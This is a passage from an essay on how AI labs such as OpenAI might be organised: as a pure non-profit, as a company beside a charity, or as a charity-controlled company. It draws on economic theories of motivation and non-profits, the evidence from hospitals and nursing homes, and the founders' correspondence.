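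This resembles OpenAI's position in early 2016. Competition from Facebook and Google raised the salaries it had to offer, but it could still hire people who believed in the project for less than those companies paid. Having to raise pay did not by itself prove that the recruits were mercenary. A lab that outbids everyone can no longer use lower pay to select for people who believe in its work, a drawback Musk overlooked in his "whatever it takes" approach.

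Besley and Ghatak assume, however, that the employer can see how motivated each worker is. They also assume that this motivation is fixed, so a bonus cannot weaken it. A new lab that is hiring quickly cannot safely rely on either assumption.

### What a good deed reveals

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, dropped the assumption that others can see a person's motives. In their model people do good for three reasons: they care about the cause, they want the reward, and they want to look generous and not greedy. Observers see what someone does but not why. They start from the average level of altruism and revise their estimate when someone does more than they expected. The weight they give to this surprise, if altruism and greed are uncorrelated and everyone cares equally about appearances, is

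σa² / (σa² + *y*²σy²)

Here *y* is the rate of reward, σa² is the variance of altruism in the population and σy² is the variance of greed. When there is no reward, the weight is 1, and people's deeds show exactly how much they care. If the two variances are equal, the weight falls to 0.5 when *y* is 1 and to 0.2 when *y* is 2. With a weight of 0.2, a deed that would have raised someone's standing by ten points without a reward raises it by two. The weight falls faster if people differ more in greed than in altruism. These numbers are in the model's own units, so they cannot be used directly to calculate the effect of a $125,000 bonus.

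A reward can discourage people from doing a good deed if they care about how they look to others. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. Without payment, 52% of the women agreed, but only 30% did when the researchers offered about $7. When the women could pass the money on to a cancer charity, 53% agreed. Among the men, 28% agreed without payment, 37% with it and 33% with the charity option. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that the women responded differently because women have more reason to want to appear caring. The experiment is some evidence that small payments can discourage some people from doing a good deed, but it is much weaker evidence about researchers choosing a job worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

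The relevant reward for a job is the pay compared with what the person could earn elsewhere. Bénabou and Tirole make a similar point: an activity starts to look greedy when it becomes profitable, which happens only once the reward covers the value of the time spent. A salary of $300,000 would therefore have reflected well on someone with an $800,000 offer from Facebook, and less well on someone whose best alternative was $250,000. Because the contract was the same, only people who knew the alternatives could tell the two cases apart.

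### Low pay can mislead too

A recruit's choice to join a lab is easiest to interpret when the lab pays exactly what she could earn elsewhere, because money then gives her no reason to go either way. Since the reward in the formula is squared, a pay cut reduces the weight just as much as a bonus of the same size. Someone who accepts a large cut may care a great deal about the mission, or may care very little about money, perhaps because he is already rich. Accepting the cut still counts in his favour, because it would deter a greedy person with no interest in the cause.

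For years Altman took no direct equity in OpenAI, and he held none of the equity-like profit-participation units that some employees received, Massa (2024) reported. Altman said he had passed up the chance because he did not need the money, according to The Information, which also counted around 400 investments he had made in other companies. His candid answer makes his lack of equity much weaker evidence of his devotion to the mission.

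Altman's lack of equity in OpenAI did not reassure investors either. By September 2024 they were "pushing hard" for him to take a stake, a source told Fortune (2024), and he was replying that they should not invest if they did not understand the "intrinsic motivation" of reaching helpful AGI sooner. They may have wanted the ordinary assurance that he would lose money if they did. Turning down a reward may not reassure a suspicious public either. Bénabou and Tirole show that people may never refuse a reward, even in public, because others could take the refusal as a bid for admiration.

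Status is also a reward, and a charity can hand it out freely. When people differ in how much they care about their image, this adds another term to the formula's denominator. If a lab pays no premium, but people vary as much in their concern for image as in their altruism, the weight is 0.5. This is the same as with a reward of 1 and no differences in concern for image. OpenAI told its recruits that they were working for humanity, and its launch made news around the world. Some recruits may have valued that status more than YC stock.

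The value a person places on power is even harder to estimate. In September 2017, the lab had no shares, so Altman held no equity in it. His motives were still unclear to Brockman and Sutskever, who had worked with him for nearly two years and wrote to him, "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you."

A low starting salary is poor evidence of selflessness in any organisation that might later hand out equity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, current and former employees and investors together held 47% of OpenAI's company when the recapitalisation closed in October 2025. Some people who joined a charity for less than Facebook would have paid them ended up far richer than Facebook would have made them. It would be unfair to conclude that they had planned this, since in early 2016 the lab had no shares and no agreed plan to issue any. That reasoning does not apply to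 people who joined after 2019.

There is good evidence that researchers accept lower pay for work they value. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several job offers at once. He compared the offers each person had received, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom to do science, which would make a simple comparison between people misleading. The more scientific jobs paid less, even when he left out the universities. The result depends heavily on comparing offers made to the same person, as one would expect if differences in ability were hiding the trade-off.

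Those biologists gave up money to do science, which is a different motive from serving the public good. OpenAI's founders understood that open science attracted researchers. In January 2016 Sutskever told Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI. Some of the researchers who took a pay cut that year probably did so for the freedom to publish, and the lab would have to give them another reason to stay once it withdrew that freedom.

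## The case for a pure non-profit

Supporters of a pure non-profit think nobody who helps decide when to release a powerful AI system should be able to get rich from the release. They would let the lab pay salaries and run a surplus that it spends on its work, but they object to anyone owning shares in the lab or in a subsidiary.

Two of OpenAI's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, supplied some of the best evidence for this view. Their September 2017 letter, which OpenAI later published, ended the talks about a for-profit. In it, they admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pushed on the question of control because "we thought that our equity is good enough". The prospect of equity alone had distracted them from who would control AGI, during what they called the highest-stakes conversation they had ever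 taken part in.

### The founders' argument

OpenAI made the case in general terms in its December 2015 launch statement. It argued that a lab "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" could concentrate on doing good. Nobody knew when human-level AI would come within reach, but when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. The founders promised to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders", encourage researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world.

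At least one phrase of the statement has changed since. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the statement on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on the dangers of AI. In that copy, the founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI's page now has only "as possible". The change may be just tidying, but a lab can edit its website whenever it likes, so supporters of the non-profit form want the commitment in a charter that a court can enforce.

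Brockman gave a more practical argument on 31 January 2018, after Musk told him that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he replied. To keep it, OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because AI was going to shake up society and "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". He also wanted the lab to work harder on safety and to refuse to risk destroying the world in a close race. He had often heard that governments mistrusted advice from companies, so he thought they would trust advice from a charity.

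Brockman described the non-profit form as an advantage over rivals as well as a duty. This makes the argument more persuasive to a lab that wants to win, but also less stable, because a lab may give up one advantage for a bigger one. In the same email he reported an "appetite" for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced its capped-profit company.

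### Two labs that are charities today

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014. It builds language models called OLMo and publishes them with their training data and code, so that outside researchers can study how they were made. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to this work over five years.

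Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, advised OpenAI at its launch. In June 2025 he started a non-profit in Montreal, LawZero, with about $30 million from donors. It aims to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system might help researchers and check the proposed actions of less trustworthy AI agents.

Ai2 and LawZero show that a charity can do serious AI research, but both are too small by the standards of the frontier to show whether a charity can lead the field. In December 2018 Musk was already telling OpenAI that "several hundred million won't be enough" to compete with Google.

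### Why a ban on profits can make a promise believable

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, gave the standard explanation for non-profits in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). A woman who pays a relief agency to feed people on another continent will never meet them, so she cannot tell whether the agency delivered all the food or half of it. If the agency has an owner, he can keep the money that wasn't spent on food. Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for cases like this, where the person paying cannot check that she got what she paid for. The law forbids the people who run a non-profit from keeping any surplus, so they have less to gain by cheating her, and she has more reason to trust them.

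Glaeser and Shleifer turned this into a model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). An entrepreneur chooses a legal form, takes the customer's money, and only then decides on the quality of the product, *q*, which no court can verify. Producing quality *q* costs *c*(*q*), and each further unit of quality costs more than the last. The entrepreneur also suffers a personal loss of *b* for every unit of quality she cuts, through a bad conscience or a damaged reputation.

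If she owns a company, she keeps whatever she saves, so she raises quality until one more unit costs her *b*. If she runs a charity, she can only spend the savings on perquisites such as nicer offices, longer holidays or an easier workload. A dollar of these is worth *d* to her, which is less than a dollar. She therefore raises quality until

*d* × *c*′(*q*) = *b*

where *c*′(*q*) is the cost of one more unit. She stops when that unit costs *b*/*d*, which is more than *b*, so the charity's product is better.

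Suppose the head of an AI lab can save $1 million by skipping a safety test, and that skipping it would trouble her as much as losing $600,000. If she owns the lab, she comes out $400,000 ahead by skipping it, so she does. If the lab is a charity, she can benefit from the saving only through perquisites. If she values those at 50 cents on the dollar, the saving is worth $500,000 to her, so she runs the test. In this example, the legal form changes her decision only if skipping the test would trouble her as much as losing between $500,000 and $1 million. Below that range she would skip the test in either case, and above it she would always run it.

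Even a selfish entrepreneur may choose to run a charity, because customers expect better quality from one and will pay more for it. But she has to take her gains as perks instead of cash, and the more profitable the business, the more she gives up. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a non-profit. They also pointed out that the promise of better quality is worthless if the founder can take customers' money, turn the charity into a company and pocket the profits. OpenAI's critics campaigned to stop it from converting into a company.

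In the model, donors can also make a charitable lab more careful without writing a contract about care. A gift to a company doesn't change the owner's decision about the test, because another dollar saved is still worth a dollar to her. In a charity, the more perquisites the head of the lab has, the less she values another. Once a gift has paid for good offices, she might value further comforts at 20 cents on the dollar, and skipping the test would then be worth only $200,000 to her. But as the charity earns more money of its own, each gift makes less difference, and Glaeser and Shleifer expect donations to fall.

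### Does the theory fit AI safety?

Caution is hard to measure even for a lab's own managers, and harder for outsiders. A customer can see whether a model writes working code, but can't easily tell whether the lab ignored a worrying result because the launch date was close. To this extent, Hansmann's reasoning applies very well.

The model applies less well to the victims of AI accidents. In the model, customers pay extra for a trustworthy seller because poor quality harms them. But most victims of a serious AI accident might never have bought anything from the lab, and its customers may not want to pay for the safety of strangers. Glaeser and Shleifer found that for-profit companies will dominate a market whose buyers do not value the hidden quality. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a charity to be more careful, but not to expect that it could support itself by selling AI.

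*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann, argued that contract failure explains charities that serve donors but confuses the analysis of non-profits that serve their own customers. The explanation for donor-serving charities fits AI safety better, because someone who gives money to protect the public is in much the same position as a donor who pays to feed distant strangers.

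The most serious difficulty is that the model assumes the head of a charity would much prefer cash to perquisites, meaning anything the charity can buy her. But an AI researcher may want a huge computing cluster and the chance to build AGI first more than she wants money. The non-distribution rule restrains greed but does little about this ambition, because it lets a lab spend its whole surplus on computers. If she values that spending at 90 cents on the dollar, skipping the test is worth $900,000 to her, so she skips it.

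Glaeser and Shleifer suggested, as a partial remedy, a board of donors or others with no interest in the perquisites. For an AI lab, that would mean directors who gain neither money nor glory when the lab is first to achieve something. Altman's "YC AI" plan would have failed this test because it put the future research director on a board of three.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the theory altogether. It argues that managers of charities also gain from poor quality, because it takes less effort, and that the right test is whether they gain enough to cheat, not how their gain compares with an owner's. In the example, if skipping the test also spared the head of the lab $200,000 worth of work, her total gain would be $700,000, and she would skip it even in a charity. The article also denies that the legal form is a useful signal, because an incompetent cheat would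 have made little profit anyway and so gives up little by founding a charity.

These criticisms show that charitable status alone doesn't make an organisation trustworthy. They are still compatible with the more modest claim that removing a large financial reward for carelessness makes carelessness less tempting, though how much less is an empirical question.

### Hospitals and nursing homes

Researchers have the most evidence on health care, where charities and companies do the same job side by side. In 2002 the physician P. J. Devereaux and colleagues pooled 14 sets of results on adult deaths in private American hospitals, each adjusted for differences such as how ill the patients were. The risk of death was 2.0% higher in the for-profit hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%), or about 510 deaths for every 500 among similar patients in non-profit ones. According to *Does Ownership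 Matter?*, an overview of such reviews, the Devereaux group also found a 9% higher risk of death at for-profit dialysis centres, and for-profit hospitals charged 19% more.

Patients were not randomly assigned to hospitals, so it matters a great deal how studies adjust for differences between them. *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care* (Eggleston, Shen and colleagues, 2006) examined 31 studies of patient outcomes and tried to explain why they disagreed. Most found no statistically significant difference between non-profit and for-profit private hospitals. As a group, the third or so that did not adjust for patients' other illnesses found worse outcomes at for-profit hospitals, while the rest found no significant difference.

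Eggleston and colleagues also warned against pooling, because many studies used the same hospitals, which makes a pooled result look more certain than it is. Devereaux's studies covered more than 26,000 hospitals, but the United States has fewer than 6,000, so they must have counted many hospitals more than once. In the version published two years later, Eggleston and colleagues reported that the pooled estimate depended on which studies they included.

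Other work on heart attacks is mixed. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that 6.26% of patients at American for-profit hospitals died during their first stay, compared with 6.53% at non-profits, before adjustment for risk. But the for-profit patients were more likely to have an unplanned readmission within 30 days.

Ferguson (2002), in *A Comment on the Devereaux et al. Meta-Analysis of Mortality*, argued that non-profit and for-profit hospitals behave much alike. When California began to pay hospitals extra for treating certain poor patients, both kinds took more of those patients, left less lucrative ones to public hospitals, and put most of the new money into financial assets. Ferguson also argued that non-profits face pressure from investors because they borrow heavily by selling bonds. A non-profit has to pay its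 bondholders even in a bad year, when a company could skip its dividend. A non-profit lab that borrowed to build data centres would be in the same position.

The evidence on nursing homes favours charities more clearly. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009), in *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, reviewed 82 studies. In 40 of them, every statistically significant measure favoured the non-profits, and in only three did every such measure favour the for-profits. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* gives the pooled results, which compare non-profit homes with for-profit ones:

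| Measure | Ratio, non-profit to for-profit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity or quality of staffing | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Pressure ulcers | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of physical restraints | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Failings found by inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

All four results are in the same direction, but only those for staffing and ulcers are statistically significant. Comondore and colleagues cautioned that many factors could affect the relationship in any particular home.

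*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used official audits of 10,168 homes and found that for-profit homes did worse in five of six categories of quality. They also charged about 10% less, so their lower quality may partly reflect their lower prices. In Sweden, *Do public nursing home care providers deliver higher quality than private providers?* found no significant difference between non-profit and for-profit homes.

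The nursing-home results fit the theory, because frail residents struggle to judge their care or move elsewhere. A ban on profits might do more good at an AI lab, where the temptation is far greater. Ferguson put the average profit margin of for-profit hospitals at about 5%, whereas people who own part of a successful AI lab can become billionaires. However, the health studies count common events such as deaths and ulcers. An AI lab's worst failure might happen once or never, so its board could not learn from such counts that staff had become careless. The health evidence makes it a little more likely that a non-profit lab would be more careful than a company, but we can't infer from it how much more careful.

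### Who disciplines a charity's managers?

A charity has no shareholders who could replace bad directors or sell their shares to someone who would. Glaeser (2002) wrote in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* that a charity's managers therefore have a degree of autonomy "almost unparalleled in the economy".

Glaeser argued that elite employees tend to gain power in non-profits, especially once the organisation is rich enough to stop worrying about donors. In 1890 American universities freely dismissed professors whose views their trustees disliked. A century later professors had much more influence over how universities were run, and senior doctors had gained similar power in hospitals. In an AI lab, the leading researchers might gain this power and direct money towards the largest and most exciting experiments.

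Supporters can reply that this is not a serious problem if the researchers care about the mission, and Glaeser agreed that such employees are often altruistic. He also found that universities and hospitals still did their basic jobs reasonably well and that looting of endowments was almost unheard of. But he attributed this mostly to competition for customers and donors. For an AI lab, competing for customers brings back the pressure to hurry that the non-profit form was meant to remove. Competing for donors is safer, though donors have trouble telling which lab is careful.

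Insiders can also enrich themselves without owning shares, by overpaying themselves or having the charity do business with companies they own. During the 2017 talks, Sutskever expected that if the founders bought the chip start-up Cerebras, they would do so through Tesla, which had a duty to its own shareholders. Deals like this are harder to spot than a high salary, and a weak board may approve them without proper scrutiny.

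Supporters of a pure non-profit reply that people usually gain much less from a non-profit salary than from equity in a company. Brockman disclosed in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion. No non-profit board could have justified a salary of that size as reasonable pay.

### Would a charity be too slow?

OpenAI's results in 2017 cast doubt on Musk's 2016 complaint that its non-profit form had reduced its sense of urgency. In July 2017 the charity had 55 staff, and in August its software beat the world's best players in one-against-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Sutskever's updates from that summer are full of ambitious deadlines, and he kept asking for more computers and people.

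Glaeser mentions a study that found non-profit hospitals slower than for-profit ones to respond when demand falls. This is some evidence that non-profits are sluggish, but shrinking a hospital is not much like inventing something in a lab. Many supporters would also welcome a slower lab if it used the time to test its systems.

A slower lab is less attractive if other labs refuse to wait. Altman assumed that nobody could stop AI. If he was right, a charity that falls behind leaves the decisions to Google or someone else. By December 2018, Musk put the chance that OpenAI would matter beside Google and DeepMind without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%", and said it needed billions of dollars a year. If donors could not have given that much, a pure non-profit could not have become the leading institution that OpenAI's launch statement promised.

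A charity can still be useful without leading the field. It can develop safety methods that companies adopt, or give governments advice from people who don't own shares in those companies. LawZero's plan depends on this. The weakness is that companies must choose to adopt the methods or governments must require them to, and a small charity can't force companies or governments to act.

Some supporters go further and argue that a careful lab should stay out of the race even if it could win, because every strong competitor makes the others hurry. Brockman came close to this in 2018 when he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Winning is indeed worthless in that case, but a charity that stays out prevents the disaster only if its absence makes the remaining labs slow down. Brockman was evidently not counting on that, since in the same email he proposed growing OpenAI to about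 900 people by the end of 2020.

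## The case for an ordinary company with a separate non-profit

In the January 2018 email where he proposed growing OpenAI to about 900 people, Brockman wrote that the lab was losing staff, "but pretty much only on comp" (pay). An ordinary company could have offered shares to its staff and to the investors he had found keener than donors. Before OpenAI existed, Musk had suggested pairing such a company with a non-profit, but only in a single sentence that left out most of the details needed to judge the idea.

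### Filling in the proposal

Suppose the founders had set up a C corporation, sold shares to investors and paid researchers partly in stock. The company would say openly that it meant to make money, and it would not ask for donations or describe its jobs as a sacrifice. The founders would also set up a charity whose directors neither worked for the company nor owned shares in it. The charity would publish research on safety and give grants to scientists elsewhere.

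Musk did not say who would own the company. He came closest to answering in September 2017, during the talks about a for-profit. According to messages OpenAI published, he wanted between 50% and 60% of the equity. He also wanted the right to appoint four directors, with three seats for the other founders, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control". He expected his influence to fall to a quarter of the votes as the board grew to 16. That month Birchall, his wealth manager, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Musk may have had something different in mind two years earlier. But one person can easily control an ordinary company, so a careful version of the proposal would limit the votes that any one shareholder could hold.

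Whether the charity should own shares is harder to decide. Without them, it would depend on donations and whatever the company chose to give. With a quarter of the shares, it could become very rich, but it would also profit from the company's recklessness. The risky release in the earlier example gained the lab $700 million on average, so the charity would gain $175 million on average, and its safety researchers would have a reason to ignore the risk. The founders could reduce this problem by giving the charity its shares at the start, when they were worth almost nothing, and requiring it to sell them steadily and invest the money elsewhere. The charity would probably end up poorer but more independent.

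Musk also left open who would own the research. Under the simplest rule, each organisation would own what its staff produce, and the charity would publish its research for anyone to use. Alternatively, the charity could own the core technology and license it to the company on conditions. That would give the charity real power, but many investors would refuse to buy shares in a company that did not own its main asset.

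### What a plain company gains

When a company tells a regulator that its new model is safe, the regulator knows the company wants to sell the model and can discount the assurance accordingly. It is harder to know how far to discount a charity's assurance, because its leaders might want a good outcome for humanity, or fame, or power. Being open about profit does not make anyone behave better, and staff who own shares in the lab still have a reason to support a dangerous release. But everyone dealing with them can see that reason and allow for it.

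The directors would also have clearer duties. In December 2024, when a charity controlled OpenAI's business, OpenAI (2024) complained that this structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". Investors were putting in billions of dollars without knowing how much weight the board would give their interests. If the company and the non-profit are separate, neither board has to weigh the other organisation's interests against those of its own.

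Recent events support the claim about access to investors. Musk started xAI in 2023, and less than three years later it was worth $250 billion. Parekh (2026) reported in the newsletter *AI* that SpaceX, xAI's new owner, listed its shares in June 2026 and that the AI lab Anthropic followed in November with the largest share offering ever. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so investors evidently don't insist on an ordinary company.

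The claim about urgency has less support. Google is an ordinary company whose staff can own shares, but Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind in August 2026 and that some insiders partly blamed low morale. One researcher's effort hardly moves the share price of a company that size, so stock may still make people hurry in a start-up.

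### OpenAI's plan of December 2024

Two weeks after OpenAI published Musk's email in December 2024, its board put forward a plan that closely resembled his suggestion.

OpenAI's board wanted to turn the business into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The non-profit would exchange its interest in the existing business for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own leaders and staff to do charitable work. Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business*, described the result as a more conventional corporation "alongside a nonprofit arm", which is close to what Musk had called a parallel arrangement.

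| | Musk's suggestion, 2015 | OpenAI's plan, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the company | C corporation | Public benefit corporation |
| Role of the non-profit | Parallel | Separate, without control |
| Non-profit's shares | Not specified | A significant stake |
| Non-profit's work | Not specified | Health care, education and science, among other fields |
| Ownership of the research | Not specified | Not specified |
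| Starting point | No organisation yet | A nine-year-old charity that controlled a business |

Whether a company starts from scratch or from an existing charity matters much more than the difference in legal form, which matters little because the directors of a benefit corporation have so much discretion. In 2015 the founders could have formed a company with their own money and owed nothing to any donor. By 2024 the charity had raised $137 million in cash, as well as computing credits, and it controlled the business and had a claim on profits above the investors' caps.

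Advisers can estimate the value of a claim on profits, but it is much less clear what a charity should accept for giving up control. Suppose the charity's claim on profits is worth $40 billion and the company offers it $50 billion in shares. The extra $10 billion could pay for many clinics and schools. But OpenAI's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and the power to stop a dangerous release may serve that mission better than any number of clinics. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, objected that the planned charitable work had no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

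Musk was already suing to block the conversion. He later testified that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies, only against turning a non-profit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. The lawsuit is therefore consistent with the 2015 email, since a separate company with its own money takes nothing from the non-profit.

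Musk also set a stricter test in court, saying that a for-profit may help a non-profit but "it can't become the main thing", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. His own proposal would probably have failed that test, because a successful frontier lab would soon become much larger than the charity beside it. He could reply that the test applies only to companies that grow out of charities. Musk also owned a competitor, which gave him a commercial motive for opposing the plan. Meta had a commercial motive too, and it urged California's attorney general to block the plan, according to The News International.

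On 5 May 2025 OpenAI withdrew the part of the plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, explained in OpenAI (2025) that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Altman gave staff the same explanation. Neither man argued that control by a charity was the better structure. The episode is therefore better evidence of how hard it is for a charity to give up control of a company than of whether founders should keep the two separate from the start.

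The revised plan kept the change investors had asked for, replacing capped returns with what Altman called "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He acknowledged that a fully normal company might find it easier to raise money, Fortune (2025) reported. But the finance chief of SoftBank, which had put $30 billion into OpenAI on terms that depended partly on the restructuring, said that nothing had really changed from SoftBank's point of view. This weakens the financial case for Musk's structure. OpenAI's investors seem to have cared more about ordinary shares than about freeing the company from the charity, although SoftBank may simply have expected the charity to use its control sparingly.

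### DeepMind and xAI

Two frontier labs show what can happen inside an ordinary company, but they test only the ordinary-company half of Musk's proposal because neither began with a parallel non-profit.

DeepMind's founders tried to undo their sale to Google. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to make the lab independent, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to release the lab. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) took this account from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. The pledge matched the sum OpenAI announced at its launch, but Google owned DeepMind and did not have to sell.

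DeepMind has benefited from remaining part of Google, whose cash let its scientists pursue long-range research without worrying much about revenue. Their work on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, helped win Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel prize in 2024. Asked whether he felt pressed to make money through things like advertising, Hassabis told Axios he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions". OpenAI, which a charity controls, was testing adverts at the time and expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. A lab with a rich and patient owner may therefore face less commercial pressure than a charity-controlled lab that must keep finding new investors.

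That freedom depends on the owner. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman, saying he wanted to focus on the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation in which Google will invest. Axios reported that Dean said the new company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests" and indicated that leaving a public company gave him more leeway. Google's directors also have wide discretion, so Dean was probably describing shareholders' expectations more than a legal barrier.

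xAI started out with a public purpose in its legal documents. Musk's company incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, committed to a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law, stricter than Delaware's on this point, required a yearly assessment of its progress and a published report, according to The Decoder. By May 2024 xAI had given up the status, as CNBC reported more than a year later. The change attracted so little notice that Altman's letter of May 2025 still listed xAI among the labs that were benefit corporations.

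SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, giving xAI's investors 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share (Profit, *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*, 2026). The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined rocket, satellite and AI business. The lab took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026). Musk holds 84% of SpaceX's votes, according to Parekh.

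If a parallel charity had owned 10% of xAI, it would have held a 2% stake in SpaceX after the merger, worth $25 billion. It could have paid for more safety research than any charity in the field. But it could not have stopped a determined majority from removing xAI's public purpose, blocked the merger or delayed a release of Grok, the company's chatbot.

### Stopping the company from outside

Sutskever raised the main objection to Musk's proposal in 2017, when he worried that a C corporation would not be "beholden" to the mission. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, similarly feared that the well-funded non-profit in the December 2024 plan would give the company too much room to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The company would decide on prices and safety measures,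 however generously the charity spent its money elsewhere.

Making the company a public benefit corporation is a weak way to protect its mission, because the directors' duty to that mission is hard to enforce. By May 2025 no court had held a Delaware benefit corporation liable for neglecting its public benefit. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did.

A contract could bind the company more tightly. The founders could have agreed to give a parallel charity the veto over dangerous releases that Altman had planned for the board of "YC AI". The charity could sue if the company broke its promise, and investors would know about the restriction before they bought shares. But the founders would have had to define a dangerous release in 2015, before anyone knew what the systems would be like. The company could dispute the definition or press the charity to amend it, and a charity that relied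 on the company's gifts might well agree. Directors who can dismiss a chief executive can respond to problems they did not foresee. Contracts are more dependable for narrow promises, such as giving the charity's researchers access to each model before release and letting them publish what they find.

Supporters of an ordinary company can also rely on the law to restrain it. In the earlier example, the lab paid for only $2 billion of a $20 billion accident. If courts made it pay the full $20 billion, its expected cost would rise from $200 million to $2 billion. That is more than the expected gain of $900 million, so a board that cared only about profit would cancel the release.

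However, a company can't pay more than it has. A lab with $5 billion would face an expected cost of only $500 million, so it would go ahead with the release. The threat of damages would stop only a lab with more than $9 billion to lose. The accidents that OpenAI's founders feared most could cause more damage than any company could pay for, so governments would need to require tests or a licence before release. Unlike a charity's veto, such rules would also bind the lab's competitors. But they depend on a regulator that can recognise a dangerous model, and the founders could not have counted on one in 2015.

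### Who benefits from donated work?

Donors to the charity may also end up funding the company's research. If the charity publishes a useful method, the company can use it for free and hire the people who invented it. Musk complained of something similar in September 2017, when he said he would be a fool to keep "providing free funding for you to create a startup".

Publishing the work openly answers part of this objection, because competitors, universities and governments can then use it on the same terms as the company. For anything the charity does not publish, it can charge the company a market price, and independent directors can check that the price is fair. The charity can also make money by holding shares in the company. OpenAI argued in December 2024 that its plan would multiply what donors had given "manyfold", and it was right about the money. After the recapitalisation, which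 left the charity in control, OpenAI valued the charity's stake at about $130 billion, more than 900 times the cash it had raised in donations.

A donor who gave money to keep AGI out of private hands might not consider that a good return. A parallel charity could avoid the misunderstanding by telling donors from the start that it would never control the company. It would still lose researchers to better-paid jobs at the company, as universities lose them to industry.

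## The case for a company controlled by a non-profit

A charity that controls a company can dismiss the people who run it, unlike a charity that operates in parallel. Supporters of this arrangement want investors to pay for the computers and the charity to appoint the directors who decide what the lab releases. In OpenAI's original version, the charity would also have collected most of the money if the lab had succeeded on a huge scale.

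In the earlier example, the risky release would, on average, earn the lab $700 million and cost the world $1.1 billion. Directors who need shareholders' votes have a strong reason to approve it, whereas directors appointed by a charity can refuse and keep their seats, provided that the charity's own board takes its purpose seriously.

Putting a charity in control also avoids handing the lab to one person. According to OpenAI, that prospect ended the 2017 talks. A charity's board can hold power that the founders would not trust one another with, and nobody can sell or inherit a seat on it.

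This structure makes it hard to attract investors, who get no vote and may lose their money if the board decides the mission requires it. In 2019 OpenAI tried to make up for this by offering investors returns of up to 100 times what they put in.

### The partnership of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff, around 100 people, into a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. A limited partnership has a general partner, who runs the business, and limited partners, who share in the profits but normally have no say in management. According to OpenAI, its non-profit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners.

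The partnership form suited the plan because Delaware law lets partners agree in advance to change or even drop the duties a general partner would otherwise owe them. OpenAI's directors could therefore owe their duties to the charity alone. A company's directors cannot drop their duty of loyalty to shareholders so easily.

Investors had to accept this in writing. Their paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box, and OpenAI told them to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Investors and employees also agreed that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". For example, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, even if investors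 got nothing.

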